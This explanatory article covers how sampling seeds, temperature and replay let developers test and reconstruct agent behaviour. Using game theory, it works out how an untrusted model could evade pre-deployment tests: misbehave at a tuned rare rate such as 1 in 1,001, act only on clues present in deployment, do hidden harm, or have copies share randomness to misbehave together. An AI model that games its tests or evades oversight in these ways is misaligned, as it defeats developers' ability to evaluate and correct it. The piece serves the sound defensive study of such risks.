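# Control over a language model's sampling randomness as a safeguard against rare misbehaviour

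## How a language model's random choices are made and who controls them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and separate software then picks one at random. A model connected to tools, so that its text runs commands, edits files or sends messages, is called an agent, and the random choice can determine what the agent does. Developers test agents before release and monitor them afterwards, but a model that misbehaves once in ten thousand runs, with nothing in its input to distinguish that run, can still pass many tests. Control over sampling randomness is a possible safeguard because the developer's own software supplies the random numbers. The developer can choose, record or reuse them to predict, test or reconstruct what a model does.

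The safeguard matters most for an *untrusted model*, one whose developer cannot rule out that it would misbehave deliberately, even though it may be harmless. The *overseer* consists of the people and software that test, monitor and investigate the model.

### From probabilities to a token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model uses its context, which is all the text available to it, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities. Software outside the model, called the *sampler*, then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select a token. That token is added to the context, and the process repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari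 and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes how a single draw can affect everything an agent does afterwards. A different token can lead to a different tool call, the tool then returns a different result, and the agent's later behaviour builds on that result.

Take an agent whose job is to free space on a full server disk. It has listed the folders, and its next token decides between two commands. One compresses old log files, and the model gives it a probability of 99.9%. The other deletes the audit log, the record of who did what on the server, and has the remaining 0.1%. The sampler lays the two probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1. Compression occupies everything from 0 up to 0.999, and deletion occupies the sliver from 0.999 to 1. A draw of 0.4173 compresses the logs. A draw of 0.9994 deletes the audit log. (Real command names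 usually span several tokens, in which case the choice falls at the first token where the two names differ.)

Which draws select deletion depends on a convention, the order in which the tokens are listed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) states the general rule, which is to put all tokens in some fixed order, add up their probabilities in that order, and return the first token at which the running total exceeds the random number. If deletion were listed first, draws below 0.001 would select it instead. The order doesn't change the probabilities, but predicting which action a given draw will produce requires knowing it.

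*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common sampling methods. Hugging Face's software and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, use the running-total method. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users, uses the "Gumbel-max trick", which gives each token its own random number from a particular bell-like distribution, adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. In the disk example, deletion's log probability is 6.9 lower than compression's (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 999), so deletion is picked only if its random number is more than 6.9 higher than compression's. That happens one time in a thousand, the same as with the running-total method.

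### Seeds and repeatable randomness

The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a single starting number, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the random number that will be used to choose the 500th token before the model has produced the first. They can't predict the token itself from the seed alone, because its probabilities depend on the 499 tokens before it, and finding those requires running the model.

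Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model produce the same text if they start with the same context and their random number generators start in the same state. The copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they select the same token. Both contexts then grow by that token and both generators advance by one draw, so the next token matches too. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this by loading two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, giving each its own generator with the same seed, and sampling forty tokens from each on an ordinary processor. The two sequences match, even though the sampler draws every token at random from the fifty most likely. The argument assumes that equal contexts give equal probabilities, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* that on production hardware a fixed seed may not reproduce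 the same output because of numerical rounding.

The generator's state matters as much as the starting seed. In another demonstration, Hydari and Iqbal run the same prompt through GPT-2 ten times in a row and often get different tokens, because every draw changes the generator's state. Resetting the generator to the original seed reproduces the original ten results. An overseer who wants to reproduce step 40 of a run needs either the state at step 40 or the seed and an exact count of the draws made since seeding.

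Fixing the seed should not distort the behaviour that the overseer wants to observe in a single run. *Break Step* (2026) examines what happens when many requests to vLLM carry the same seed. The draws then depend only on the seed, the step and the token, so unrelated requests receive identical random numbers at identical steps, which creates correlations across requests. Each request's output on its own is still an exact sample from the model's probabilities, and no test on one request can reveal that others shared its draws. This result holds for a fixed model, but does not hold if the developer trains the model further on text that came from those same draws.

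### The model sets the odds and the developer's software makes the draw

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, describes sampling as a function that takes the model's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the next token. The function is deterministic because the random number comes from outside it. In one of Simmons's examples, a model asked to flip a coin gives heads a probability of 51% and tails 49%. With this same model, a sampler that always takes the most likely token returns heads every time, while one that draws from the two most likely tokens gives a nearly fair coin.

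An untrusted model can therefore influence a random choice only through the probabilities it assigns. It can put 0.1% on deleting the audit log, but it cannot control which runs select deletion. The selected token is added to the model's context for the next step, but the random number never is. The model can condition any later output on that token, so it can in effect toss a coin by splitting its probability between two words and then acting on whichever is selected.

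Developers already use their control over sampling commercially, to watermark AI-written text so that it can be detected. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the sampling, not the training. In their experiments, the seed for each token comes from a secret key and the four preceding tokens. Google built the method into its Gemini models, and feedback on nearly 20 million live responses showed no loss of quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same technique for Claude models. Where several words would do equally well, the choice depends on a random number, and the watermark changes only where that number comes from. Anthropic extended the watermark to several older models in November 2026, according to its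 *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

A developer can replace the source of randomness under a deployed model without retraining it and without users noticing. A watermark key gives less control than a seed, though. SynthID-Text first samples a pool of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and then uses keyed scores to eliminate candidates in pairs, so the key controls only part of the randomness.

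"The developer" means whoever runs the sampler, which is the user if the model's weights are free for anyone to download. Some companies that sell access to their models let customers set the random seed, but they usually warn that the same seed may not produce identical output.

### Temperature and truncation

Whoever runs the sampler can also reshape the odds before the draw. *Temperature* divides every score by a number $T$ before the softmax:

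$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. Between two tokens the effect is simple, since the odds go to the power $1/T$. Compression leads deletion by 999 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the lead is 999 squared, or 998,001 to 1, and the rare action falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A temperature of 2 works the other way and raises it to about 3%. As the temperature approaches zero the sampler approaches *greedy decoding*, which always takes the likeliest token and needs no random number at all.

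*Truncation* discards unlikely tokens. The common form, top-p sampling, ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With a threshold of 99%, "compression" reaches the threshold alone, so "deletion" is discarded. A related form, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, so $k=2$ would keep "deletion". Top-p can also keep rare tokens. If a thousand tokens had a probability of 0.1% each, a 99% threshold would keep 990 of them.

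These settings can almost eliminate a rare action that depends on a single unlikely token, but a rare outcome can also result from many ordinary tokens. Suppose the agent writes out some reasoning before it acts, and at ten points two words are equally likely. Each possible sequence of ten words has a probability of 1 in 1,024, close to the 0.1% of the original example. If the model deletes the audit log after one of those sequences and compresses old logs after the others, the deletion is rare even though no step contains an unlikely token. Changing the temperature leaves the two words at each point equally likely, and truncation at 99% keeps both, so neither setting makes the deletion less likely.

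| Sampler setting | Rare action decided by one token | Rare action after one pattern of ten even choices |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 3.1% | 0.098% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.098% |
| Temperature 1, truncation at 99% | 0 | 0.098% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 or 100%, depending on how ties break |

Greedy decoding removes the chance element, so for a given input the agent either always deletes the audit log or never does. However, it tends to produce repetitive text. An overseer also cannot list every possible continuation to find those in which the agent misbehaves. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of only twenty tokens.

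Some developers now restrict customers' control over these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests to these two models, which launched in November 2026. Some values return an error. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released a month earlier, can reject the same parameters.

### Running an agent again

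Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has gone wrong, and the overseer has this log:

1. The user asks the agent to free enough space for tonight's backup.
2. The agent runs a command that lists the largest folders.
3. The server returns the list: 310 gigabytes of old logs and 40 gigabytes of audit records, with a note that nobody reviews the audit records at weekends.
4. The agent deletes the audit records.

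The overseer can go back to the point between steps 3 and 4 and rerun the model in several ways. One is to *resample*, which means running the model from that point with a new seed. If the model gave deletion a 0.1% probability, a thousand resamples will produce one deletion on average, and in most of the others the agent will sensibly compress old logs.

To *replay* is to run the model from the same point with the same seed and the same recorded inputs. The sampler draws 0.9994 again and the deletion happens again. Replaying a longer stretch of the run requires the recorded inputs because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a seed cannot keep a database or a web page from changing. The overseer therefore has to give the agent the tool results from the log instead of calling the tools again.

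In an *edited rerun*, the overseer changes something in the context before running the model again. For example, the overseer might remove the note about weekends. If the probability of deletion then fell to 0.01%, only draws from 0.9999 to 1 would lead to deletion, and with the old draw of 0.9994 the model would compress the logs. Customers of a commercial model have less freedom to do edited reruns than its developer. With Claude Fable 5.2, a request fails by default if the customer alters earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that the model produced after them. The customer can have the system drop that reasoning, but then the rerun differs from the original by the missing reasoning as well as the edit.

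Resampling does not need the original seed, but a replay does, and so does an edited rerun that reuses the old draw. If the software takes a fresh seed from the machine's clock for each run and stores nothing, the overseer cannot recover the 0.9994 that the agent acted on. That draw is then *private randomness*, a random outcome that a model can act on but its overseer can neither predict nor reproduce. This possibility is central to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes an observer who can learn only the probabilities of a machine's actions from one who can learn the action itself.

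A seed is a single number that takes almost no space to store, and a developer who stores it can reproduce the sampler's draws. An untrusted model might still spread its misbehaviour over many innocuous tokens, or try to use chance events outside the sampler, so it is unclear whether controlling the draws gives the overseer an advantage that the model cannot undo.

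## Why rare and unpredictable behaviour requires randomness

An agent with *perfect recall*, meaning one that remembers everything it has done, never does better by choosing at random if its surroundings do not react to its plans. Choosing at random among fixed plans gives an average payoff between that of the worst plan and that of the best, so the agent does at least as well by following the best one. The same holds if it randomises at each step, because it could have made all its random draws at the start and followed the resulting plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) likewise states that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise. Randomising can help when the surroundings do react. For example, a penalty taker with a flawless memory still has a reason to randomise, because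 a goalkeeper who expects a shot to the left will dive left.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent gains something from deleting the audit log, knows that the developer will test it exactly 1,000 times before deploying it, and remembers each test. Its best plan is to compress old logs in all 1,000 tests and delete the audit log on the first run after deployment. This plan uses no randomness, so controlling the sampler does not help the developer stop it.

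The developer could make the number of tests unpredictable. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who picks the number at random, with every number from zero to some maximum equally likely, and deploys the model if it behaves well in every test. The model is assumed to prefer staying out of deployment to behaving well in it. Its best reply is still a fixed plan to misbehave at the first opportunity. With a maximum of 999 tests, the developer catches it 999 times in 1,000. In the remaining case, the developer draws zero tests and must deploy the model untested, which a developer who suspects the model will not want to do. Chen and colleagues prove that if the developer can back out at that point, and the model has perfect recall, testing leaves the developer no better off than deciding on the initial suspicion alone.

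### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of how forgetting changes this comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

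A driver who plans to exit will do so at the first exit and get 0. A driver who plans to continue will pass both and get 1. Getting home requires two different actions at two places that look the same, and no fixed plan can produce that. Now let the driver continue with probability $p$ at each exit, with a fresh draw each time. The driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability $p(1-p)$, and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. The average payoff is

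$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25, which is better than the motel's. The best choice is $p = 2/3$, which gives 4/3. The driver then gets home two times in nine, ends up in the dangerous area three times in nine and sleeps at the motel four times in nine.

The driver has *imperfect recall*, the condition of an agent that cannot tell apart two situations it faces or remember which came first. The term also covers milder kinds of forgetting, but here a single journey passes through both of the places that the driver confuses. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness and prove a 1957 result by Isbell that randomising helps only when it is present. If no journey passes through two places that the agent confuses, the probability of each action there enters the average payoff only once. The payoff then rises or falls in a straight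 line as that probability changes, so the agent can always do at least as well by making the action certain or ruling it out. For the driver, $p$ enters twice and is multiplied by itself, so the payoff follows a curve that can peak at a value of $p$ between 0 and 1.

The example is also famous for a dispute about what the driver should do on reaching an exit. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so it seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. Redoing the calculation with that belief changes the best probability of continuing to 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein regard this conflict as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning and when at an exit differ but do not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent sticks to the plan that was best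 at the outset. This is a natural assumption for a language model insofar as training fixes the weights, and therefore the probabilities for any given context, before a run begins, but it is less natural if the model reasons at length during the run about where it might be.

### Copies of a model as one forgetful agent

A language model begins each run with only its context and remembers nothing from earlier runs unless the developer gives it some form of memory. Tewolde and colleagues therefore suggest treating the copies of an agent that act in simulations and the copy that acts in the real world as a single agent with imperfect recall. Isbell had already treated an organisation in this way, as one decision maker whose members share interests, act at different times and follow the same instructions. For copies of a language model, the weights serve as the instructions.

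The driver's first exit corresponds to a test of the model, the second to a real use, and exiting to misbehaving. If the model misbehaves in the test, the developer never deploys it. Complying in the test and then misbehaving in deployment corresponds to getting home, and complying both times corresponds to ending up at the motel.

A deterministic model given the same input twice either misbehaves both times or complies both times, so one test shows how it will act on that input. To misbehave on only some runs with the same input, the model needs a random draw. It can vary its behaviour without one if the input changes, for example by misbehaving only on certain dates. A model can also need randomness for harmless reasons. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system running on many phones that cannot communicate for a day. To find out what people like, the system should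 show different things on different phones, but if all the copies are in the same situation, only chance can make them differ.

### A game of 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculate how rarely a coding assistant would misbehave if it were trying to pass the tests. The assistant can write either secure code or code with a deliberate vulnerability. The developer runs 1,000 tests and, if none reveals a vulnerability, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always complies, or misaligned, in which case it gains from planting vulnerabilities in deployment. The analysis assumes only that the model acts as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it has desires or understands its situation.

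A naive calculation assumes that a misaligned model misbehaves on 1% of runs, whatever the developer does. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be very strong evidence that the model is aligned. But the rate need not stay at 1% if the model adjusts to the tests.

In their second calculation, the model cannot tell tests from deployment, and it chooses the rate $q$ at which it misbehaves, independently on each run. Misbehaving once in deployment has a payoff of 1, complying once has a payoff of $u$, and failing to reach deployment has a payoff of 0. The model's expected payoff is the probability of passing every test multiplied by the total payoff from 10,000 uses:

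$$(1-q)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,\bigl[\,q + (1-q)u\,\bigr]$$

Take the simplest case, $u = 0$, in which complying in deployment is worth no more than staying out of it. The model then has to maximise $(1-q)^{1000}q$. The slope of this expression is

$$(1-q)^{999}\,\bigl[(1-q) - 1000q\bigr]$$

which is zero when $1-q = 1000q$, so the best rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate the model passes all the tests with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it passes, it plants about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. Other rates do worse for the model:

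| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Harmful acts if deployed | Average, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 500 | 13.5% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 36.8% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60.6% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 1 | 0.9 |

Testing still catches the misaligned model 63% of the time and limits a model that slips through to one harmful act per thousand uses. But a clean record is much weaker evidence of alignment than the naive calculation suggests. It lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, rather than to below 1 in 20,000.

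Running more tests reduces the harm but hardly changes the model's chance of passing. With 10,000 tests, the best rate falls to about 1 in 10,000, and a deployed model commits about one harmful act instead of ten. The chance of passing remains 37%, because $(n/(n+1))^n$ approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows.

The game also assumes that the developer keeps using the model for all 10,000 runs whatever happens. If the developer instead recognises the first harmful act in deployment and withdraws the model at once, at most one harmful act can succeed, and the model maximises $(1-q)^{1000}\,[1-(1-q)^{10{,}000}]$. The model's best rate drops to about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, it passes the tests 79% of the time and, once deployed, has a 10 in 11 chance of committing a harmful act. Careful monitoring after release therefore makes misbehaviour rarer but also harder to find in testing.

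### What compliance is worth to the model

The 1-in-1,001 answer is very sensitive to $u$. For other values of $u$, Kovařík and colleagues give the best rate as

$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{1-u}\cdot\frac{1000}{1001}$$

If $u = 1/1001$, then $1-u$ equals $1000/1001$ and the best rate is zero. For any larger $u$ the formula gives a negative number, which means the model should never misbehave, because deployment is too valuable to risk. At $u = 1/1001$, complying 10,000 times is worth as much to the model as ten harmful acts, and a model that never misbehaves is certain to get that value. Misbehaving at the old rate would produce ten harmful acts only if the model passed the tests, which it does 37% of the time.

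| Payoff of complying once ($u$) | Best rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Harmful acts if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.20% | 13.5% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 36.8% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 60.7% | 5 |
| 1/1001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in their more general version. If a misaligned model would rather comply in deployment than not be deployed, it can be deterred from misbehaving at all. If it would rather not be deployed, enough tests will almost certainly catch it.

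Rare, deliberately randomised misbehaviour is therefore the best policy only when the model is almost indifferent between complying in deployment and never being deployed. With 1,000 tests, a model that values compliance even one-thousandth as much as misbehaviour does best by always complying. The cutoff is higher when the developer runs fewer tests. With ten tests it is 1/11, so a model that valued compliance at 5% of misbehaviour would still misbehave some of the time. The game does not predict that untrusted models will misbehave once in a thousand runs. A model might also have a 0.1% rate for reasons that involve no calculation, such as an accident of training. Such a model also depends on a random draw to behave differently on identical inputs, and it has the same 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

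### Independent seeds and one shared seed

Raising $1-q$ to the power of 1,000 assumes 1,000 independent draws, and whether the draws are independent depends on the developer's seeds. If the developer runs the same input 1,000 times with the same seed, on hardware that reproduces runs exactly, all 1,000 outputs will be identical and amount to a single observation. A behaviour with a 1-in-1,000 probability then goes undetected 99.9% of the time, compared with 37% if each run has its own independent seed.

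If the developer runs all 1,000 tests with one seed and then deploys with fresh ones, the tests provide no more information than a single test. With a single test and $u = 0$, the model's best rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 2. It passes half the time and then misbehaves in about 5,000 of the 10,000 uses. If deployment instead reuses the tested input and seed, the developer has already seen the output. A model that misbehaves on that draw fails the test, and any model that passes complies in all 10,000 uses, so a misaligned model gains nothing whatever probabilities it chooses.

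That guarantee covers only the exact combinations of input and seed that the developer has run. Changing a word of the input can change the probabilities, so the same seed may produce a different output. For a fixed prompt, the developer might as well store and reuse the tested answer. An agent that reads new files and messages on each run would rarely have the same context twice.

Sharing a seed across different inputs can spoil a test too. *Break Step* found that vLLM gives requests with the same seed the same random numbers at the same steps. Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 different disk-cleaning tasks, reaches its decision at the same step in each, and chooses deletion whenever the random number falls between 0.999 and 1. With a shared seed, either all 1,000 tests show deletion or none do. Developers who fix seeds to make their tests reproducible should therefore use a different,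 independently chosen seed for each run and record them all.

The two ways of seeding correspond to a distinction in game theory. A *mixed strategy* is a plan that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Under imperfect recall, the timing of the random draws also matters, so game theorists reserve "mixed" for a plan in which the player draws once at the outset and follows the result throughout. They call a plan *behavioural* if the player makes a fresh draw at every decision. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, each kind of plan can produce any pattern of outcomes that the other can.

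The equivalence fails in the absent-minded driver problem. A driver who tosses one coin in the bar will either take the first exit or pass both, so the driver never gets home and the average payoff is 0.5. Tossing a new coin at each exit raises the average to 1.25. Sharing one seed between tests and deployment puts the model in the position of the driver who tosses once. Independent seeds let the model randomise separately each time it receives an input, which is the only way it can comply in the test and misbehave later on the same input.

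A single random draw can work better than a separate draw for each choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forgetful penalty taker who must choose a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, and who can score only if the two choices match. A single coin toss that settles both choices always makes them match, whereas separate tosses match only half the time. The paper leaves such single-toss plans out of its analysis because an agent could carry them out only with a device that correlates its choices, which would be a form of memory. For a language model, a shared seed supplied by the developer is such a device.

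Some harm requires two copies of the model to misbehave together, for example when one writes flawed code and another has to approve it. If each copy misbehaves on one run in a thousand and their random draws are independent, both misbehave together once in a million runs. If they share a seed and reach their decisions at the same step, with the harmful choice in the same part of the sampling range, both misbehave together once in a thousand runs. So although sharing seeds between a test and a later use protects the developer, sharing them between copies that check each other's work can increase the risk of harm.

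### When deployment reveals itself

Everything so far assumes that the model cannot tell a test from real use. If it always can, it complies in every test and misbehaves in every real use, so testing reveals nothing about its behaviour once deployed. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), an earlier theoretical paper, takes seriously the objection that a capable agent could always tell the two apart by performing some randomly chosen experiment, but argues that tests can be indistinguishable from reality in practice, at least under certain conditions. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) concludes from experiments on recent models that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test.

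Partial knowledge is the more realistic case, and it can defeat testing almost as thoroughly. Kovařík and colleagues consider a model that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes finds conclusive evidence of where it is. Suppose a share $s$ of real uses contains something that could never appear in a test. The model can safely misbehave whenever it sees this. If it misbehaves at rate $q$ on everything else, and complying is again worth nothing, its expected payoff is

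$$(1-q)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,\bigl[\,s + (1-s)q\,\bigr]$$

This is the earlier formula with $s$ in place of $u$, so the cutoff is the same. Once the model can recognise more than 1 in 1,001 real uses as real, its best strategy is to misbehave only in those and comply everywhere else. If it can recognise 1% of real uses, it passes every test and commits about 100 harmful acts, ten times as many as when it could not tell real uses from tests. Running more tests doesn't help, because the model complies in all of them. Controlling the sampler doesn't help either, because the model now follows a fixed rule and needs no random draw.

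When the clues are in the tests, extra tests do reduce the harm, because some of them will carry no clue. Suppose nine tests in ten are recognisable as tests and no real use is recognisable. The model complies in those nine and misbehaves on about 1% of inputs that carry no clue. It still passes testing 37% of the time, and a deployed model commits about 100 harmful acts.

The two cases suggest that a developer should worry most about clues that appear only in deployment. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will almost certainly catch a misaligned model that would rather stay out of deployment than comply in it. Their result allows clues of any accuracy but requires every clue to appear in tests with at least some minimum frequency. Such a model must misbehave after at least one kind of clue, and the tests will eventually include that clue often enough to expose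 it. The frequency requirement is hard to meet in practice because the developer has to imitate everything that might convince the model it is deployed.

### Harm that tests miss and motives the game leaves out

The game also assumes that the developer recognises every harmful act and can treat a single one as proof of misalignment. But an aligned assistant that accidentally introduces a vulnerability once in a thousand runs would fail at least one of the 1,000 tests 63% of the time, so a developer who rejected every model that failed once would reject many aligned ones. A misaligned assistant might also have some way of doing harm that the developer would never notice. When Kovařík and colleagues add such an option, worth more to the model than compliance but less than open misbehaviour, the model never complies.

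In the testing game's formula, hidden harm takes the place of compliance. If hidden harm is worth even 1/1001 as much as open misbehaviour, the model's best plan is to do hidden harm on every run and never misbehave openly. This plan is also a fixed rule that requires no randomness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for the tasks with the greatest economic value, such as those that involve long-term planning, because these may also be the hardest to evaluate and simulate.

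A third assumption is that the model cares only about what happens in deployment and that not being deployed is worth nothing to it. A model that also gained something from misbehaving in tests would misbehave more often and be easier to catch. The same might be true of a model that expected the developer to replace it with another that had similar aims, a possibility Chen and colleagues leave for later work. Such a model loses less by failing, which has the same effect as lowering $u$ in the table above.

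Finally, real tests cover many kinds of task. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of problems for testing algorithms. In these problems, a developer examines an agent in several scenarios before deploying it. The agent may always behave well in one scenario in order to reach another where it gains more by misbehaving. For example, a language model may write 1,000 harmless essays to protect its chance to write code. It still faces the driver's problem when it writes the code. If it can't distinguish the coding tests from real work, it needs a random draw to misbehave on some runs and not others.

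## What an overseer gains by predicting the draw as well as knowing the odds

A random draw hides a model's next action only from an overseer who cannot predict the draw. In their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues work out how much this matters when one party must decide whether to trust another. In their example, Bob chooses a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it before dealing with it. *Pure-strategy simulation* tells her which action the robot will take, while *mixed-strategy simulation* tells her only the probability of each action.

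Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the robot uses its own random number generator to play each move a third of the time. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her win. Pure-strategy simulation lets her see which move the robot is about to play, so she can win every time. The difference disappears if Bob makes the random choice himself and sends a robot that can only play rock, because either kind of simulation then reveals the move.

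An overseer who has a model's weights, its context and the sampler's seed can in principle compute the next action before it happens, which is pure-strategy simulation. Even unlimited resampling gives only the odds of each action. For the disk-cleaning agent, it would show that the model deletes the audit log once in a thousand runs, but not whether it will do so on the next run. Random choices made during training have already shaped the weights, so an overseer can see their effects without knowing any seed.

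### Cooperation when Alice can predict the action

In the paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, with which it can make a profit of $40,000. If she lends the money, the robot can cooperate by splitting the profit equally, or defect by stealing the loan. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
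| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice has lent the money, Bob earns more from a robot that steals it. Alice expects this, so she walks out instead of lending. The game has no other *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which neither player can do better by changing only their own plan. Both players get nothing, although they could earn 20 by cooperating.

Now let Alice pay 2 to learn the robot's action. If she always paid, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save money by not checking. If she never paid, he would send a thief. In equilibrium both of them randomise. Let $d$ be the probability that the robot defects. Trusting blindly and simulating are equally good for Alice when

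$$20(1-d) - 100d = 20(1-d) - 2$$

The right-hand side contains no loss from defection because Alice walks out when the simulation shows that the robot will defect. The solution is $d = 2\%$. Bob earns 20 from a cooperative robot whatever Alice does, and 100 from a robot that defects if she trusts it blindly. He is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly one time in five, so she simulates the other four times. On average Alice earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20. The robot robs her in only 0.4% of their dealings, because it has to defect when she hasn't simulated it.

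Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) had already analysed a similar game in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They call a game a *generalised trust game* if both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. They proved that, subject to a technical condition on ties, an outcome that both players prefer becomes possible in every such game if predicting the action takes few enough resources.

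Their analysis also shows that making simulation cheaper does not make Alice use it more often. If the price falls from 2 to 0.2, she still simulates four times in five, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent and he doesn't pay for the simulation. Instead, the robot defects less often, with its rate falling from 2% to 0.2%. Prediction does not guarantee cooperation. If Bob is certain to send a thief, Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation, so walking out remains an equilibrium.

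### Why knowing only the odds fails

Suppose instead that the simulation tells Alice only the probability $p$ that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it then earns her, on average,

$$20p - 100(1-p) = 120p - 100$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. (The paper's figure of 83.5% is a small slip.) Bob can see that Alice will still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and that it earns him 20.8 instead of 20, so he has a reason to keep lowering the rate. He can go below 85%, the rate at which Alice just recovers the 2 she paid for the simulation, because she has already spent that money by the time she sees the odds. She will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time.

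At that rate Bob would earn 33.3, and Alice would earn nothing and lose the cost of the simulation. She does better not to simulate, and without simulation the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. Knowing the odds therefore doesn't change the outcome for either player.

The threshold depends on how much harm misbehaviour does compared with the value of good work. Suppose an agent's good work is worth 1 unit to a developer and a single harmful act does 10,000 units of damage. By the same calculation, using the agent is worthwhile as long as it misbehaves less than once in 10,001 runs. An agent that exploited the developer's knowledge of its odds would misbehave at just under that rate. An agent could therefore have a second reason to misbehave rarely on purpose, besides needing to pass a fixed number of tests.

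Kovařík and colleagues prove that this failure occurs in any finite two-player game where the simulated player sees the other's move before replying and never chooses a reply when another would leave both players better off. In such games, revealing the odds never creates an equilibrium that improves on all the existing ones for both players. The simulated player can threaten the harshest reply to every move except the one it wants, and offer just enough to make that one worth choosing. Alice then gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself without simulating. The lending game meets the condition on move order because the robot acts only after it has the money. An agent that decides what to delete after a developer has given it access to a server is in a similar position.

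### Partial trust and fixed thresholds

The same paper describes a way round this result. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, and the robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Under partial trust, cooperation earns each of them 10, while defection costs her 25 and earns Bob 25. Her average payoff is $10p - 25(1-p)$, or $35p - 25$. She prefers full trust only if

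$$120p - 100 \ge 35p - 25$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below that rate, Alice switches to partial trust and his average payoff falls from 29.4 to about 11.8. Lowering the rate further can raise it to at most 14.3 before Alice walks out, so he stops at 88.2%. Alice now earns 5.9 from trusting such a robot, which is more than the cost of the simulation.

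Both players make a profit when simulation still costs 2. Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that is certain to steal the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time, then either trusts fully or walks out depending on what she learns. The rest of the time, she trusts partially without simulating.

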